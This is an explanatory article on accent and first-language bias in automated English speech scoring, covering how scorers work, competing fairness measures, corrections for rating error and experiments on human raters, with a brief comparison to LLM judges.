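# Accent and first-language bias in automated speech scoring, and its lessons for LLM judges

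## How automated speaking tests produce a score, and what counts as bias

Automated speech scoring uses software to grade recorded speech. A learner of English answers questions aloud, and the software turns the recording into a proficiency score, either alone or alongside a human examiner. Universities use these scores in admissions, schools in placing pupils in classes, and governments in visa decisions. The technology has been in practical use for about twenty years. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) gives 2006 as the date of the first working version of SpeechRater, the scorer of the American test maker Educational Testing Service (ETS).

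Someone who grew up speaking Japanese and someone who grew up speaking German will usually sound different in English, even when they speak it equally well. Researchers want to know whether automated scoring software gives them equal scores. Most studies record each person's first language (L1) and use it as a rough stand-in for accent. A related question about large language models (LLMs) that grade other language models' answers is how much the grade depends on the quality of an answer and how much on the way it is written. Both questions depend on what a score should measure.

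### One answer, from microphone to score

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, ran a scorer of the classic design on answers from a large English speaking test. Each test-taker answered six questions, with 45 seconds or a minute for each. Trained human raters gave every answer a single mark from 1 to 4, using a rubric that covered delivery, language use and content. The scorer was built to predict that mark from the recording.

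Working systems start with a filter. *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses* describes the architecture of SpeechRater, where the filter removes recordings that the software cannot sensibly score, such as those with no speech.

The recording then goes to a speech recogniser, which produces a transcript. Loukina and her colleagues used one trained on 800 hours of non-native English from 8,700 speakers of more than 100 first languages. Early scorers relied on recognisers built for L1 English speakers and coped badly with learners, as Cai, Naismith and colleagues (2025) recount in *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer*. The measures of grammar and vocabulary come from the transcript, so a word that the recogniser gets wrong counts as a word the speaker chose. Errors can also make the speaker's English look better than it was. Cai and colleagues,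 who work for the Duolingo English Test, show examples in which Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, drops hesitations and repetitions and corrects some mistakes.

Next, the software computes features, which are numbers that each describe one aspect of the answer. Loukina's scorer used 77. Some measured fluency, such as how fast a person speaks and where the pauses fall, while others measured pronunciation, grammar or vocabulary. None measured content, although the human raters took it into account. The correlations between individual features and the human marks ranged from 0.05 (almost none) to 0.63.

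Accent affects the score most directly through the pronunciation features. *Improved Pronunciation Features for Construct-driven Assessment of Non-native Spontaneous Speech* (Chen, Zechner and Xi, 2009) describes a two-step method for computing them. A recogniser suited to non-native speech first identifies the words spoken. The software then aligns those words with a reference acoustic model, a statistical description of how each English sound should be pronounced, and measures how well the recording fits. The choice of speakers for the reference model therefore partly determines which accents fit it.

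Finally a formula combines the features. Loukina and her colleagues used ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that discourages large weights:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + \dots + b_{77} z_{77}$$

Here each $z$ is a feature and each $b$ a weight. The fitting procedure chooses weights that bring the predictions close to the human marks on about 20,000 training answers. Those marks, the human criterion, are the procedure's only definition of good English. If the raters marked down a certain accent, and some feature varies with that accent, the fitted weights will also lower the scores of speakers who have it. Loukina and her colleagues acknowledge that their human marks may contain bias, but set the possibility aside for simplicity. Finally, the software combines a person's scores on the separate questions into a total, which the test provider reports on its own scale.

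### Scorers that skip the features

Newer scorers leave out the hand-made features. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) compares the classic design with two neural ones. The text grader feeds the transcript to a pre-trained BERT-type language model, which the developers have trained further to output a score. The audio grader does the same with the raw sound wave and a pre-trained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0. Both learn their own internal description of an answer. This can capture qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether an argument hangs together, but it leaves no list of 77 features for a test provider to inspect. Some designs recover part of the lost transparency. *CASA* (2026), for example, keeps sound and transcript in separate branches of one network.

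Gao and colleagues worry about shortcuts, which are properties of an answer that are easy to extract and predict the human mark but aren't what the mark is meant to measure. They cite an attempt to fool an automated essay scorer in which the most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the top score from the machine and the lowest from a human reader. To test for a shortcut, they compare how strongly a property correlates with the machine's scores and with the human marks. If the correlation with the machine's scores is much higher, the machine relies on the property too heavily. In their speaking data, the human marks had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of words, which is reasonable, since better speakers say more in the time. The scores from both the text grader and the audio grader correlated even more strongly with length.

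Gao and colleagues studied length, not accent, but a grader could plausibly use accent as a shortcut too. Accent runs through the whole recording, and if speakers of some L1 had low marks in the training data, their accent predicts low marks. Unlike an audio grader, a text grader has no direct access to accent, but it may still infer L1 from the recogniser's mistakes or from phrasing carried over from the first language. Researchers have shown that software can often identify a learner's L1 from writing alone.

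### What a score should measure

Test researchers have a vocabulary for this, and four of its terms are indispensable.

A *construct* is the ability or quality that a score is meant to measure. In a driving test it is the ability to drive safely in traffic.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* means differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. If the seat in a driving-test car does not adjust, and short candidates lose marks because they cannot see over the bonnet, their marks partly reflect height. A sudden hailstorm during one candidate's test also has nothing to do with driving ability, but it is as likely to affect a tall candidate as a short one, so it makes the test less accurate without making it unfair to either group.

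*Reliability* is consistency across repeated measurements. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms three times in a row is reliable, even if the person on it weighs 65.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. For example, the reading on an accurate bathroom scale is valid as a measure of a person's weight but much less valid as a measure of their fitness, and improving the scale would not change that.

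*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), from a standard handbook, describes a fair test as one that measures as much of the construct as possible, regardless of a person's irrelevant characteristics. A complaint of accent bias in a speech scorer is therefore a claim of construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that scores differ by accent in a way that differences in spoken English ability do not explain.

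### Agreement with human raters

Developers usually defend a scorer by showing that it agrees with human raters. The most common statistic is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a straight line that slopes upward. Subtracting the same amount from every machine score doesn't change the correlation. If a human gives four answers the marks 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the machine gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the machine marked every speaker one point lower.

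Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does register the lost point. It starts from the squared distance between the two marks for each answer, so that a miss by two points costs four times as much as a miss by one, and compares the total with what chance would produce if the same marks fell on the answers at random:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed squared disagreement}}{\text{squared disagreement expected by chance}}$$

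Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The four answers above give 0.71.

Both statistics barely change when a scorer treats a small group differently. If a scorer that correlates with human marks at 0.850 deducted 0.3 standard deviations from a tenth of test-takers because of their accent, whatever their ability, the overall correlation would fall only to 0.847. Yet for a person near a cut-off, that deduction could decide a university place.

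A machine that agrees with human raters better than they agree with one another is only weak evidence that its scoring is fair. In Loukina's data, two human raters correlated at 0.66 on the same answers, and the machine correlated with the human marks at 0.71. Each rater has quirks and off days, and a model fitted to thousands of marks from many raters averages most of those out, but it cannot average out a prejudice that the raters share. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a scorer that also agrees with raters better than they agree with one another, and still warns that a high correlation does not make an opaque system trustworthy.

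### Group averages, equal ability and unequal accuracy

People who argue about biased tests often have different comparisons in mind. The simplest is between group averages. In Loukina's corpus, human raters gave German speakers an average of 3.35 on the four-point scale and Japanese speakers 2.29. A real gap in spoken English would not be surprising, because German, unlike Japanese, is closely related to English, and schooling differs as well. An automated scorer that accurately predicted the human marks would reproduce the gap.

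The National Council on Measurement in Education, the American professional body for test research, wrote *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) in reply to a campaign against college admissions tests. The Council argued that blaming a test for group differences in average scores is "like blaming a thermometer for global warming". The comparison holds if the test measures accurately, but a difference in averages cannot show whether it does. The Council also quotes the profession's joint standards, under which group differences should prompt "heightened scrutiny" for bias.

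A second comparison holds ability fixed. Suppose that among speakers who deserve a 3, German speakers get 3.1 from the machine on average and Japanese speakers get 2.8. Ability cannot explain this difference, so the scorer may be biased. The difficulty is deciding what score a speaker deserves. Researchers need a matching variable, a measure of ability that tells them which speakers count as equal, and most of them use the human marks. If the raters and the machine penalise the same accent to the same degree, speakers whom the raters marked alike will also get similar scores from the machine, and the comparison will not detect the bias.

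A machine can also score one group less accurately than another even when both groups' average scores are right. For example, it might usually be within a quarter of a point for Spanish speakers but often a full point out for Telugu speakers, too high as often as too low. These errors would cancel out in the Telugu speakers' average, but some individuals would miss out on places they had earned, and others would get places they had not earned.

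Unequal scores at equal ability and unequal accuracy both suggest a faulty scorer, where unequal averages only give a reason to look. (Even then, "suggest" is the right word, since the statistics can misfire when groups differ widely in ability.)

### Why accent is a hard case

Most speaking tests score pronunciation on purpose, so accent is not irrelevant to the score in the way that eye colour would be. The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), the six-level scale from A1 to C2 that many language tests use to report results, describes pronunciation at each level. A speaker whose words listeners cannot make out has a problem with spoken English, and a scorer that ignored it would leave out part of what the test is meant to measure. So when speakers of one first language get lower pronunciation scores than equally fluent speakers of another, that alone does not establish bias.

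*Accentedness* is how noticeably a person's speech differs from that of L1 speakers, and *intelligibility* is whether a listener understands the words. A listener may understand every word despite a strong accent. Cai and colleagues point to research on functional load, which is how much English relies on a contrast between two sounds to tell words apart. Swapping "l" and "n" turns "light" into "night", and many other word pairs depend on the same contrast, so its functional load is high. Saying "dis" for "this" is just as audible but rarely confuses anyone. In experiments by the linguists Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing, listeners found speakers harder to understand when they made substitutions with a high functional load than when they made ones with a low functional load.

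If a speaker says "dis" and "dat" throughout but everybody understands them, whether a deduction counts as bias depends on the test's norm. A test with a native-speaker norm measures closeness to, say, British or American speech, so the deduction is correct measurement by that standard. Under an intelligibility norm, the same deduction is construct-irrelevant variance, and it is bias if it falls mainly on speakers of certain languages. An auditor therefore can't define what would count as a bias finding without saying which norm applies.

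Over the past two decades, applied linguists have moved towards judging speech by its intelligibility, partly because so much English is now spoken among people who all learned it as a second language. But intelligibility depends on the listener. Someone who has spent years among Vietnamese speakers will catch words that another listener misses. Similarly, several automated scorers use the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript as a sign of intelligibility, and that confidence depends partly on whose speech the developers trained the recogniser on.

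Cai and colleagues tried to build the intelligibility norm in from the start. They collected ratings of 2,624 speech samples on a six-point rubric drawn from the CEFR and trained a neural pronunciation scorer to predict them. The scorer reached a QWK of 0.81 against the human ratings, compared with 0.87 between pairs of human raters. Whisper's confidence reached 0.69, and goodness of pronunciation, an older measure that estimates how likely it is that each expected sound occurred, reached 0.60. The same neural design reached only 0.65 when trained on a public dataset with different rating criteria. That drop shows how much a scorer depends on its training data, but the norm can't explain all of it, because the public dataset also consisted of short sentences read aloud by Mandarin speakers.

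*New research in Language Learning*, Duolingo's own summary, describes the result as a model built around "intelligibility, not imitation" and says an updated version is in operational use. The slogan slightly oversimplifies, because the rubric also covered the articulation of sounds and the melody of speech. A rater could therefore deduct marks for an accent feature that didn't prevent listeners from understanding any words, and the scorer would learn to do the same.

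### The same problem with a language model as examiner

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates other models' outputs. A developer gives it a question, one or two answers and usually some grading instructions, and it returns a mark or picks the better answer. Developers use judges, much as test providers use speech scorers, because people are slow and expensive. They often check the judge against human voters, who read two answers and choose the one they prefer. Speech assessment already has something close to an LLM judge. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (2026) gave learners' recordings and a rubric to a general-purpose audio model, Qwen-Audio-Instruct, without first training it on marked examples. The parts of the two settings correspond roughly as follows.

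| Speaking test | Evaluation of language models |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | Evaluated model |
| Spoken English ability | Quality of the answer |
| Accent | Writing style |
| Human rater | Human voter |
| Automated speech scorer | LLM judge |

Style is a hard case for the same reason as accent. Clear writing is part of a good answer, but bullet points or a chirpy tone may not be, so someone has to decide which features of style count toward quality before a preference for one style can be called bias. Voters are a less reliable basis for that decision than raters, because they typically have no rubric or training. An LLM judge may also have to grade answers it generated itself, a problem that doesn't arise in automated speech scoring.

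## Simulated scorers: why fairness measures can contradict each other

If an automated scorer gives Japanese speakers lower scores than human raters do, it may be penalising a Japanese accent, or the comparison may be misleading. These are hard to tell apart with a commercial scorer, because nobody knows in advance whether it is fair. Loukina and colleagues therefore built simulated scorers. They knew which ones used the speaker's first language, so they could check whether the usual fairness measures led to the right conclusion.

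Loukina and colleagues chose the test-takers so that the language groups would differ in few other ways. In ordinary test data, some languages are scarce, and people in different countries may take different versions of the test. The researchers selected 742 speakers of each of six languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish), about half from each of two versions, which gave them 26,710 answers from 4,452 people. They trained the scorers on three quarters of the answers and evaluated them on the remaining 6,768. Most answers had one human mark, but about 6% had two, and the correlation of 0.66 between raters comes from those answers.

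### Four measures of a group difference

The standard measure is the machine-human gap. An auditor converts the machine scores to z-scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and does the same with the human marks. A group's gap is its average machine z-score minus its average human z-score:

$$\text{gap}_g = \bar z_{S,g} - \bar z_{H,g}$$

Here $S$ is the machine score, $H$ the human mark and $g$ the group. A gap of −0.2 for Japanese speakers means that their standing relative to everyone else is 0.2 standard deviations lower in the machine's scores than in the raters' marks. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed further evaluation when the gap exceeds 0.1 in either direction. Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey of ETS write that, in their experience, this kind of comparison is the most common fairness check (in *Advancing Natural Language Processing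 in Educational Assessment*, edited by Yaneva and von Davier, 2023). A recent competition to score answers from America's national school assessment required no other fairness check.

Loukina and colleagues proposed three more measures, all based on the scoring error $S - H$, the machine's score minus the human mark. Each is the $R^2$ from a linear regression, which is the share of the variation in the error that first language accounts for.

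*Overall accuracy* concerns the size of the errors, so the regression predicts the squared error, $(S-H)^2$, from first language. A high $R^2$ means the machine scores some groups less accurately than others.

*Overall difference* concerns the direction of the scoring errors. The regression predicts $S - H$, the machine score minus the human score, from first language. A high $R^2$ means that machine scores are higher than human scores for some groups and lower for others.

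*Conditional difference* compares people of equal ability, with the human mark as the matching variable. The auditor first predicts $S-H$ from the human mark alone, then adds first language:

$$S - H = a + cH + b_{\text{L1}}$$

The measure is the increase in $R^2$ between the two regressions. Test researchers use the same idea, called differential item functioning, to find unfair questions.

### Four invented scorers

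Each invented scorer was a linear regression that predicted the human mark from an artificial input. The random scorer used a random number. Two others used the human mark plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the scorer Loukina and colleagues call "perfect" and 0.5 points for the one they call "almost perfect". The country scorer used only the test-taker's native country and the country where they sat the test. It is unfair because two people with the same pair of countries get the same score however well they speak. The other three scorers do not use first language, so a measure of language bias should show no bias in them.

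| Invented scorer | Correlation with human marks | Gap, German | Gap, Japanese | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −0.78 | +0.63 | 2.0% | 18.9% | n.s. |
| Noise of 0.2 | 0.97 | −0.02 | +0.02 | n.s. | 1.2% | n.s. |
| Noise of 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.13 | +0.11 | 0.3% | 5.8% | n.s. |
| Country | 0.44 | +0.93 | −0.70 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

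(The percentages are shares of variation that first language accounts for, and "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 1% level.)

Only the conditional difference gave the right answer for all four scorers. The scorer with noise of 0.5 crossed the 0.1 threshold for German and Japanese speakers, although it had no information about anyone's first language. On overall difference, the country scorer appeared fairer than a scorer that agreed almost perfectly with the raters.

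The false alarms arise because any regression with an imperfect input pulls its predictions towards the average. With a correlation of 0.83, an answer that the raters marked 4 gets about 3.6 on average, and one they marked 1 gets about 1.5. This happens equally to speakers of every language. But 41% of the German speakers' answers got a 4 from the raters, compared with only 2% of the Japanese speakers' answers, 63% of which got a 1 or a 2. The pull therefore lowered the German speakers' average from 3.35 to 3.16 and raised the Japanese speakers' average.

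When a scorer depends only on the human mark and on noise unrelated to first language, a simple rule gives the gap:

$$\text{gap}_g = -(1-r)\,\bar z_{H,g}$$

Here $r$ is the scorer's correlation with the human marks. German speakers' marks averaged about 0.79 standard deviations above the overall mean, so at $r = 0.83$ the expected gap is −0.17 × 0.79, or −0.13, as in the table. For Japanese speakers, who averaged 0.62 below the mean, it is +0.11. To confirm that the distribution of marks was responsible, Loukina and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,700 answers, chosen so that every language had the same number of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s. The gaps fell below 0.02 for the three scorers that did not use first language, but stayed large for the country scorer.

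The country scorer nearly passes on overall difference because a regression on country gives each group roughly its own average mark. German speakers average about 3.35 from both the machine and the raters, so the errors within the group cancel out. But if a German and a Japanese speaker both earned a 3, the machine scores them about a point apart. The machine-human gap did detect a problem with this scorer, but for a reason that has little to do with fairness. The scorer's predictions vary less than half as much as human marks, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences between groups. The two measures therefore gave opposite results, even though both compare a group's average machine score with its average human mark.

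When groups differ in average ability, a scorer that makes mistakes will generally violate at least one of two definitions of fairness. Johnson and McCaffrey distinguish these definitions, which come from machine learning. Under *separation*, people of the same ability get the same machine scores, whatever their group. Under *sufficiency*, people with the same machine score have the same ability, whatever their group. The scorer with noise of 0.5 satisfies separation, since an answer that deserves a 4 gets 3.6 on average in every language group. It doesn't satisfy sufficiency, because among answers that get 3.3 from the machine, those from German speakers deserve a higher score on average. More of them are 4s that the regression has pulled down.

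Loukina and colleagues say that no definition of fairness is more important in principle, but that the choice depends on how the scores are used. Equal accuracy might be enough for a system whose scores nobody compares across countries, but a scorer that failed on conditional difference would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international test. Conditional difference seems the right measure for a complaint about accent bias, because such a complaint concerns equally able speakers.

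### Three real scorers

Loukina and colleagues then trained three types of working scorer on the same answers. The baseline was the 77-feature scorer already described. The per-language design used six scorers, each trained only on speakers of one language. The reduced scorer kept 34 of the 77 features.

They chose the 34 features using an analysis called differential feature functioning, which runs the conditional regression on each feature instead of on the scoring error. Among answers with the same human mark, first language accounted for between less than 0.1% and 11% of a feature's variation, with a median of 3.4%. They dropped every feature above 3%.

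| Real scorer | Correlation with human marks | Gap, German | Gap, Japanese | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 77 features | 0.71 | +0.08 | −0.26 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Per-language | 0.72 | +0.35 | −0.24 | 0.3% | n.s. | 13.5% |
| Reduced, 34 features | 0.67 | −0.07 | −0.18 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Like the country scorer, each of the six per-language scorers centres its predictions on its own group's average. This removes the overall difference but more than doubles the conditional difference. Two recordings with identical features could get different scores because one speaker had entered "Japanese" on the registration form. The per-language design raised the correlation with human marks by only 0.01.

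Dropping features had the opposite effect. It halved the conditional difference and lowered the correlation by 0.04, but it more than doubled the overall difference, because a less accurate scorer moves everyone's scores closer to the mean.

For German speakers, the baseline scorer's bias changes direction with the measure. Compared with Spanish speakers, the reference group, they scored 0.11 points too low on overall difference and 0.16 points too high on conditional difference. The bias changed in the opposite direction for Chinese speakers, from +0.09 to −0.10, and for Korean speakers, from +0.06 to −0.11. Loukina and colleagues attribute the German result to the distribution of marks. They think the scorer does favour German speakers at equal proficiency, but it also pulls scores towards the mean, which lowers this high-scoring group's scores by more than the bias raises them. In the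 subset with identical distributions of marks, the German advantage was 0.20 points and the Japanese disadvantage was 0.31.

That explanation assumes that the human mark equals the speaker's proficiency. Loukina and colleagues made this assumption knowingly, and it is the weakest part of the analysis.

### The trouble with matching on a single human mark

Suppose a Japanese speaker and a German speaker each get a 3 from one rater. Japanese speakers average 2.29 on this test, so a 3 probably includes some good luck, such as a generous rater. German speakers average 3.35, so a 3 is more likely to include bad luck. If a hundred other raters marked many such pairs of answers, the Japanese speakers' marks would average about 2.7 and the German speakers' about 3.15. A scorer that reproduced those averages would be as fair as the raters, yet the conditional regression would count the gap of over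 0.4 points as bias, because it treats speakers with the same mark from one rater as equally able.

The invented scorers could not expose this problem. Two of them took the human mark as their input, including the luck in it, so the mark was a perfect matching variable for them. The random scorer did not respond to ability, so a mismatch in ability could not affect its scores. The country scorer was unfair to begin with. A real scorer works from the recording, which contains no information about the luck in the human mark.

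Johnson and McCaffrey make this criticism of Loukina and colleagues, warning that a regression on the observed mark can lead auditors to reject fair scores as unfair. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters here, though the estimate is a new calculation that neither group made.

It needs the reliability of a mark within one language group. The human marks have a variance of about 0.56. Since two raters correlate at 0.66, the other 34% of that variance, or 0.19, is rating error. Differences between the groups' averages account for another 0.11, which leaves a variance of about 0.46 within a typical group. Error therefore makes up 0.19/0.46, or 42%, of the variation within a group, and the within-group reliability $\rho$ is 0.58. For a fair scorer, the expected conditional difference between a group and the Spanish speakers is then

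$$b\,(1-\rho)\,(\bar H_g - \bar H_{\text{Spanish}})$$

where $b$ is the number of points by which the machine score rises for each point of true ability. If the scorer doesn't pull scores towards the mean, $b$ is 1. For a scorer that does, $b$ is roughly the square of its correlation with true ability. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the formula for that correlation. Here it is 0.71/√0.66, or 0.87, so $b$ is 0.76. The ranges below run between the two values.

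| First language | Average human mark | Reported conditional difference from Spanish | Expected from rating error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.74 | n.s. | −0.06 to −0.08 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 to −0.13 |
| German | 3.35 | +0.16 | +0.14 to +0.18 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | −0.33 | −0.20 to −0.26 |
| Korean | 2.63 | −0.11 | −0.09 to −0.12 |

Rating error alone would produce almost all of the pattern. A perfectly fair scorer would show about the same apparent favour to German speakers and about the same apparent penalties for Chinese and Korean speakers. For Japanese speakers, between 0.07 and 0.13 points remain unexplained.

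The calculation assumes that rating errors are random, equally large in all six groups and unrelated to accent, and that fair machine scores rise in a straight line with ability. It also depends on the correlation of 0.66 between raters, which comes from only about 400 answers if 6% of the evaluation set had two marks. With a sample that small, the correlation could easily be off by 0.06. If it were really 0.60, the expected figure for Japanese speakers would be −0.26 to −0.31, leaving almost nothing to explain. If it were 0.72, the expected figure would be −0.15 to −0.22.

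The machine-human gap is a partial check because it doesn't involve matching. Johnson and McCaffrey show that a scorer that satisfies separation has a gap of zero only if it correlates with true ability exactly as strongly as a single human mark does. The baseline scorer correlates more strongly (0.87 against 0.81), so a fair version of it would show a gap of about +0.06 for German speakers and −0.05 for Japanese speakers. The reported gaps were +0.08 and −0.26, so again only the Japanese result needs explaining.

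So the scorer probably gave Japanese speakers lower scores than the raters did, though the gap is smaller than the conditional difference suggests. Accent is one possible cause. Another is that the raters considered content and the scorer didn't, which would put any group whose content was better than its delivery at a disadvantage. The matched subset can't settle the matter, because Loukina and colleagues equalised the groups on the same single marks, which gives it the same flaw as the regression.

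### Correcting for rating error

Psychometricians have ways to deal with a noisy matching variable, provided that some answers have two human marks. They define an answer's true score as the average mark it would get from all possible raters. The disagreement between two raters on the same answers gives an estimate of the error variance $\sigma^2_e$, and the variance of the observed marks is then

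$$\operatorname{var}(H) = \operatorname{var}(T) + \sigma^2_e$$

where $T$ is the true score. In *errors-in-variables regression*, one of two methods that Johnson and McCaffrey propose, the analyst subtracts $\sigma^2_e$ from the variance of the human marks before estimating the group differences. The other, a structural equation model, treats the true score as an unobserved quantity behind both the human marks and the machine score, and tests whether the relation between true score and machine score is the same in every group. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, had proposed a further correction, which combines the human and machine scores into one matching variable.

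Johnson and McCaffrey tried their two methods on three questions from a reading test for American middle-school pupils, with racial and ethnic groups in place of first languages. Their simple scorer predicted marks from pairs of adjacent letters. On two questions the group differences were tiny. On the third, which had a four-point scale, Asian pupils got 0.22 points more than American Indian and Alaska Native pupils with the same true score. Asian pupils had repeated words from the question more often, and the scorer gave credit for letter pairs in those words. The structural equation model found a statistically significant violation on one of the questions with tiny differences, but the errors-in-variables regression did not. Both methods assume that the raters are fair.

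Everyday practice has adopted only part of this. RSMTool, an open-source program from ETS for evaluating automated scorers, includes the measures of Loukina and colleagues. It used to compute the machine-human gap by dividing the difference between a group's average machine and human scores by a single standard deviation. According to RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the developers dropped that formula because it was "very sensitive to score distributions". The program corrects some of its accuracy statistics for rating error but still computes the conditional difference from the observed human mark.

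Essay-scoring researchers have adopted the same three measures. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses an essay's human score as a proxy for the pupil's proficiency, *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes the measures as standard in the field, and *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applies them to French certification exams. When the human scores are noisy and the groups differ in average ability, the uncorrected conditional difference tends to make the weaker group look underscored.

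### Removing features as a remedy

Under the same assumptions as before, rating error would give even a perfectly fair scorer a conditional difference of about 3% if it had the baseline's accuracy, and about 2% if it had the reduced scorer's. The reported differences were 6.2% for the baseline and 3.0% for the reduced scorer, so dropping 43 features seems to have removed most of the excess over a fair scorer. The reduced scorer was also closer to fair than its raw figure suggests.

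Loukina and colleagues probably gave up more accuracy than they needed to, because they screened the features by matching on the same noisy human marks, which works against the features that measure ability best. A feature with no language bias and a correlation of 0.63 with human marks, the highest among the 77, would have about 2.4% of its variation attributed to first language through rating error alone. That uses up most of the 3% allowance before any real difference or chance fluctuation is counted. A feature that barely measured ability would still have the whole allowance. Johnson and McCaffrey suggest screening features with the corrected regression, and warn that removing features can still distort what the score measures or greatly reduce its accuracy.

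Their alternative is to keep the features and change the weights. During training, the developer adds a penalty that grows with the estimated group differences, so fitting trades some accuracy for smaller differences. On the third reading question, a fairly strong penalty removed much of the difference between groups, while the share of variation in true scores that the machine accounted for fell from 0.62 to about 0.60. However, the penalty doesn't depend on what a feature measures, so it can reduce the weight of a feature that belongs to the construct as readily as one that doesn't. Johnson and McCaffrey also point out that removing differences between language groups could create new ones between men and women.

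## Experiments on human raters and accent

Loukina and colleagues assumed that human raters are fair on average, and so did Johnson and McCaffrey when they corrected the method. If raters penalise an accent, a scorer fitted to their marks will learn the penalty. Researchers have tested the assumption by playing the same recordings to different kinds of listener. Because the recordings are the same, the speaker's English can't explain any difference in the marks.

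### Examiners who know the accent

IELTS is an English test for study and migration, and its speaking part is a face-to-face interview with an examiner. Carey and Mannell (2009), in *The contribution of interlanguage phonology accommodation to inter-examiner variation*, asked 99 IELTS examiners in India, Hong Kong, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea to mark recordings of three interviews, one each with a Cantonese speaker from Hong Kong, a Korean and an Indian. All three candidates had received a 6 for pronunciation in the live test, on a scale that then had only four marks (2, 4, 6 and 8). Each examiner filled in a questionnaire that showed whether they had had prolonged exposure to each accent.

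| Candidate | 6 or higher from familiar examiners | 6 or higher from unfamiliar examiners | 6 or higher at the candidate's home centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66% | 42% | 90% |
| Korean | 83% | 59% | 100% |
| Indian | 77% | 42% | 95% |
| All three | 75% | 47% | 95% |

The differences are large enough to matter to a candidate. IELTS averaged four marks, one of them for pronunciation, and rounded the result to a whole number. A pronunciation mark of 4 instead of 6 therefore lowered the average by half a point and could lower the rounded score by a full point. IELTS has since adopted a nine-point pronunciation scale, so an examiner with a slight doubt no longer has to deduct two points.

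Familiarity explains only part of the pattern. Without the ratings from each candidate's home centre, the published counts give 63% for familiar examiners and 47% for unfamiliar ones, so the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to 16. In New Zealand, 19 of the 21 examiners knew the Chinese accent, but only 8 of the 21 gave the Chinese candidate a 6 or higher. Shared nationality doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since the examiners in Korea were all L1 English speakers and all gave the Korean candidate at least a 6. In a later article, *Does a rater's familiarity with a candidate's pronunciation affect the rating*, Carey, Mannell and Dunn (2011) called for research into bias at test centres.

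The experiment used one candidate per accent, so it's unclear how far the results would hold for other Korean or Indian speakers. The examiners also listened in large groups and couldn't see the candidates' faces, so Carey and Mannell drew no conclusions about the live interview.

### Raters who have studied the language

*Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias* (Winke, Gass and Myford, 2013) used a larger set of speakers. They were 72 people who took TOEFL, ETS's English test for university applicants, with 24 native speakers each of Spanish, Chinese and Korean. The 107 raters, mostly learners of one of these three languages, scored 432 of the speakers' answers. Raters who had learned Spanish were significantly more lenient towards Spanish speakers, and raters who had learned Chinese were significantly more lenient towards Chinese speakers. Winke and colleagues reported no such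 result for Korean.

According to Winke, Gass and Myford's (2011) longer report on the experiment, *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study and the Evaluation*, these raters had four hours of training beforehand, and only some of them gave significantly inflated ratings. With this many ratings, a small preference can reach statistical significance, so the finding is better evidence that the leniency exists than that it would change many people's results.

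### How many-facet Rasch analysis separates raters from speakers

A low mark may mean a weak speaker, a hard question or a harsh rater. Winke and colleagues separated these with many-facet Rasch analysis, the standard tool for the purpose in language testing. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) explains that it extends a simpler model, which has only test-takers and questions, by adding further "facets" such as raters. A common version is

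$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that speaker $n$ gets mark $k$ from rater $j$ on task $i$. The speaker's ability is $\theta_n$, the task's difficulty $\delta_i$ and the rater's severity $\alpha_j$, while $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of getting mark $k$ rather than the mark below it. Higher ability makes the higher mark more likely, and a harder task or a harsher rater makes it less likely.

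The software can estimate all these quantities at once because raters mark some of the same answers. If Anna consistently marks the same answers lower than Ben, and Ben marks about as high as Carla, then Anna is severe, and the software raises its ability estimates for the people she marked. This works only if a chain of shared answers links all the raters. Otherwise, a severe rater with average speakers would look the same as an average rater with weak speakers.

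To find bias, the analyst checks whether a rater's severity changes with the speaker's first language. For example, a rater who has studied Spanish might be as strict as other raters with Chinese and Korean speakers but give Spanish speakers higher marks than the statistical model predicts.

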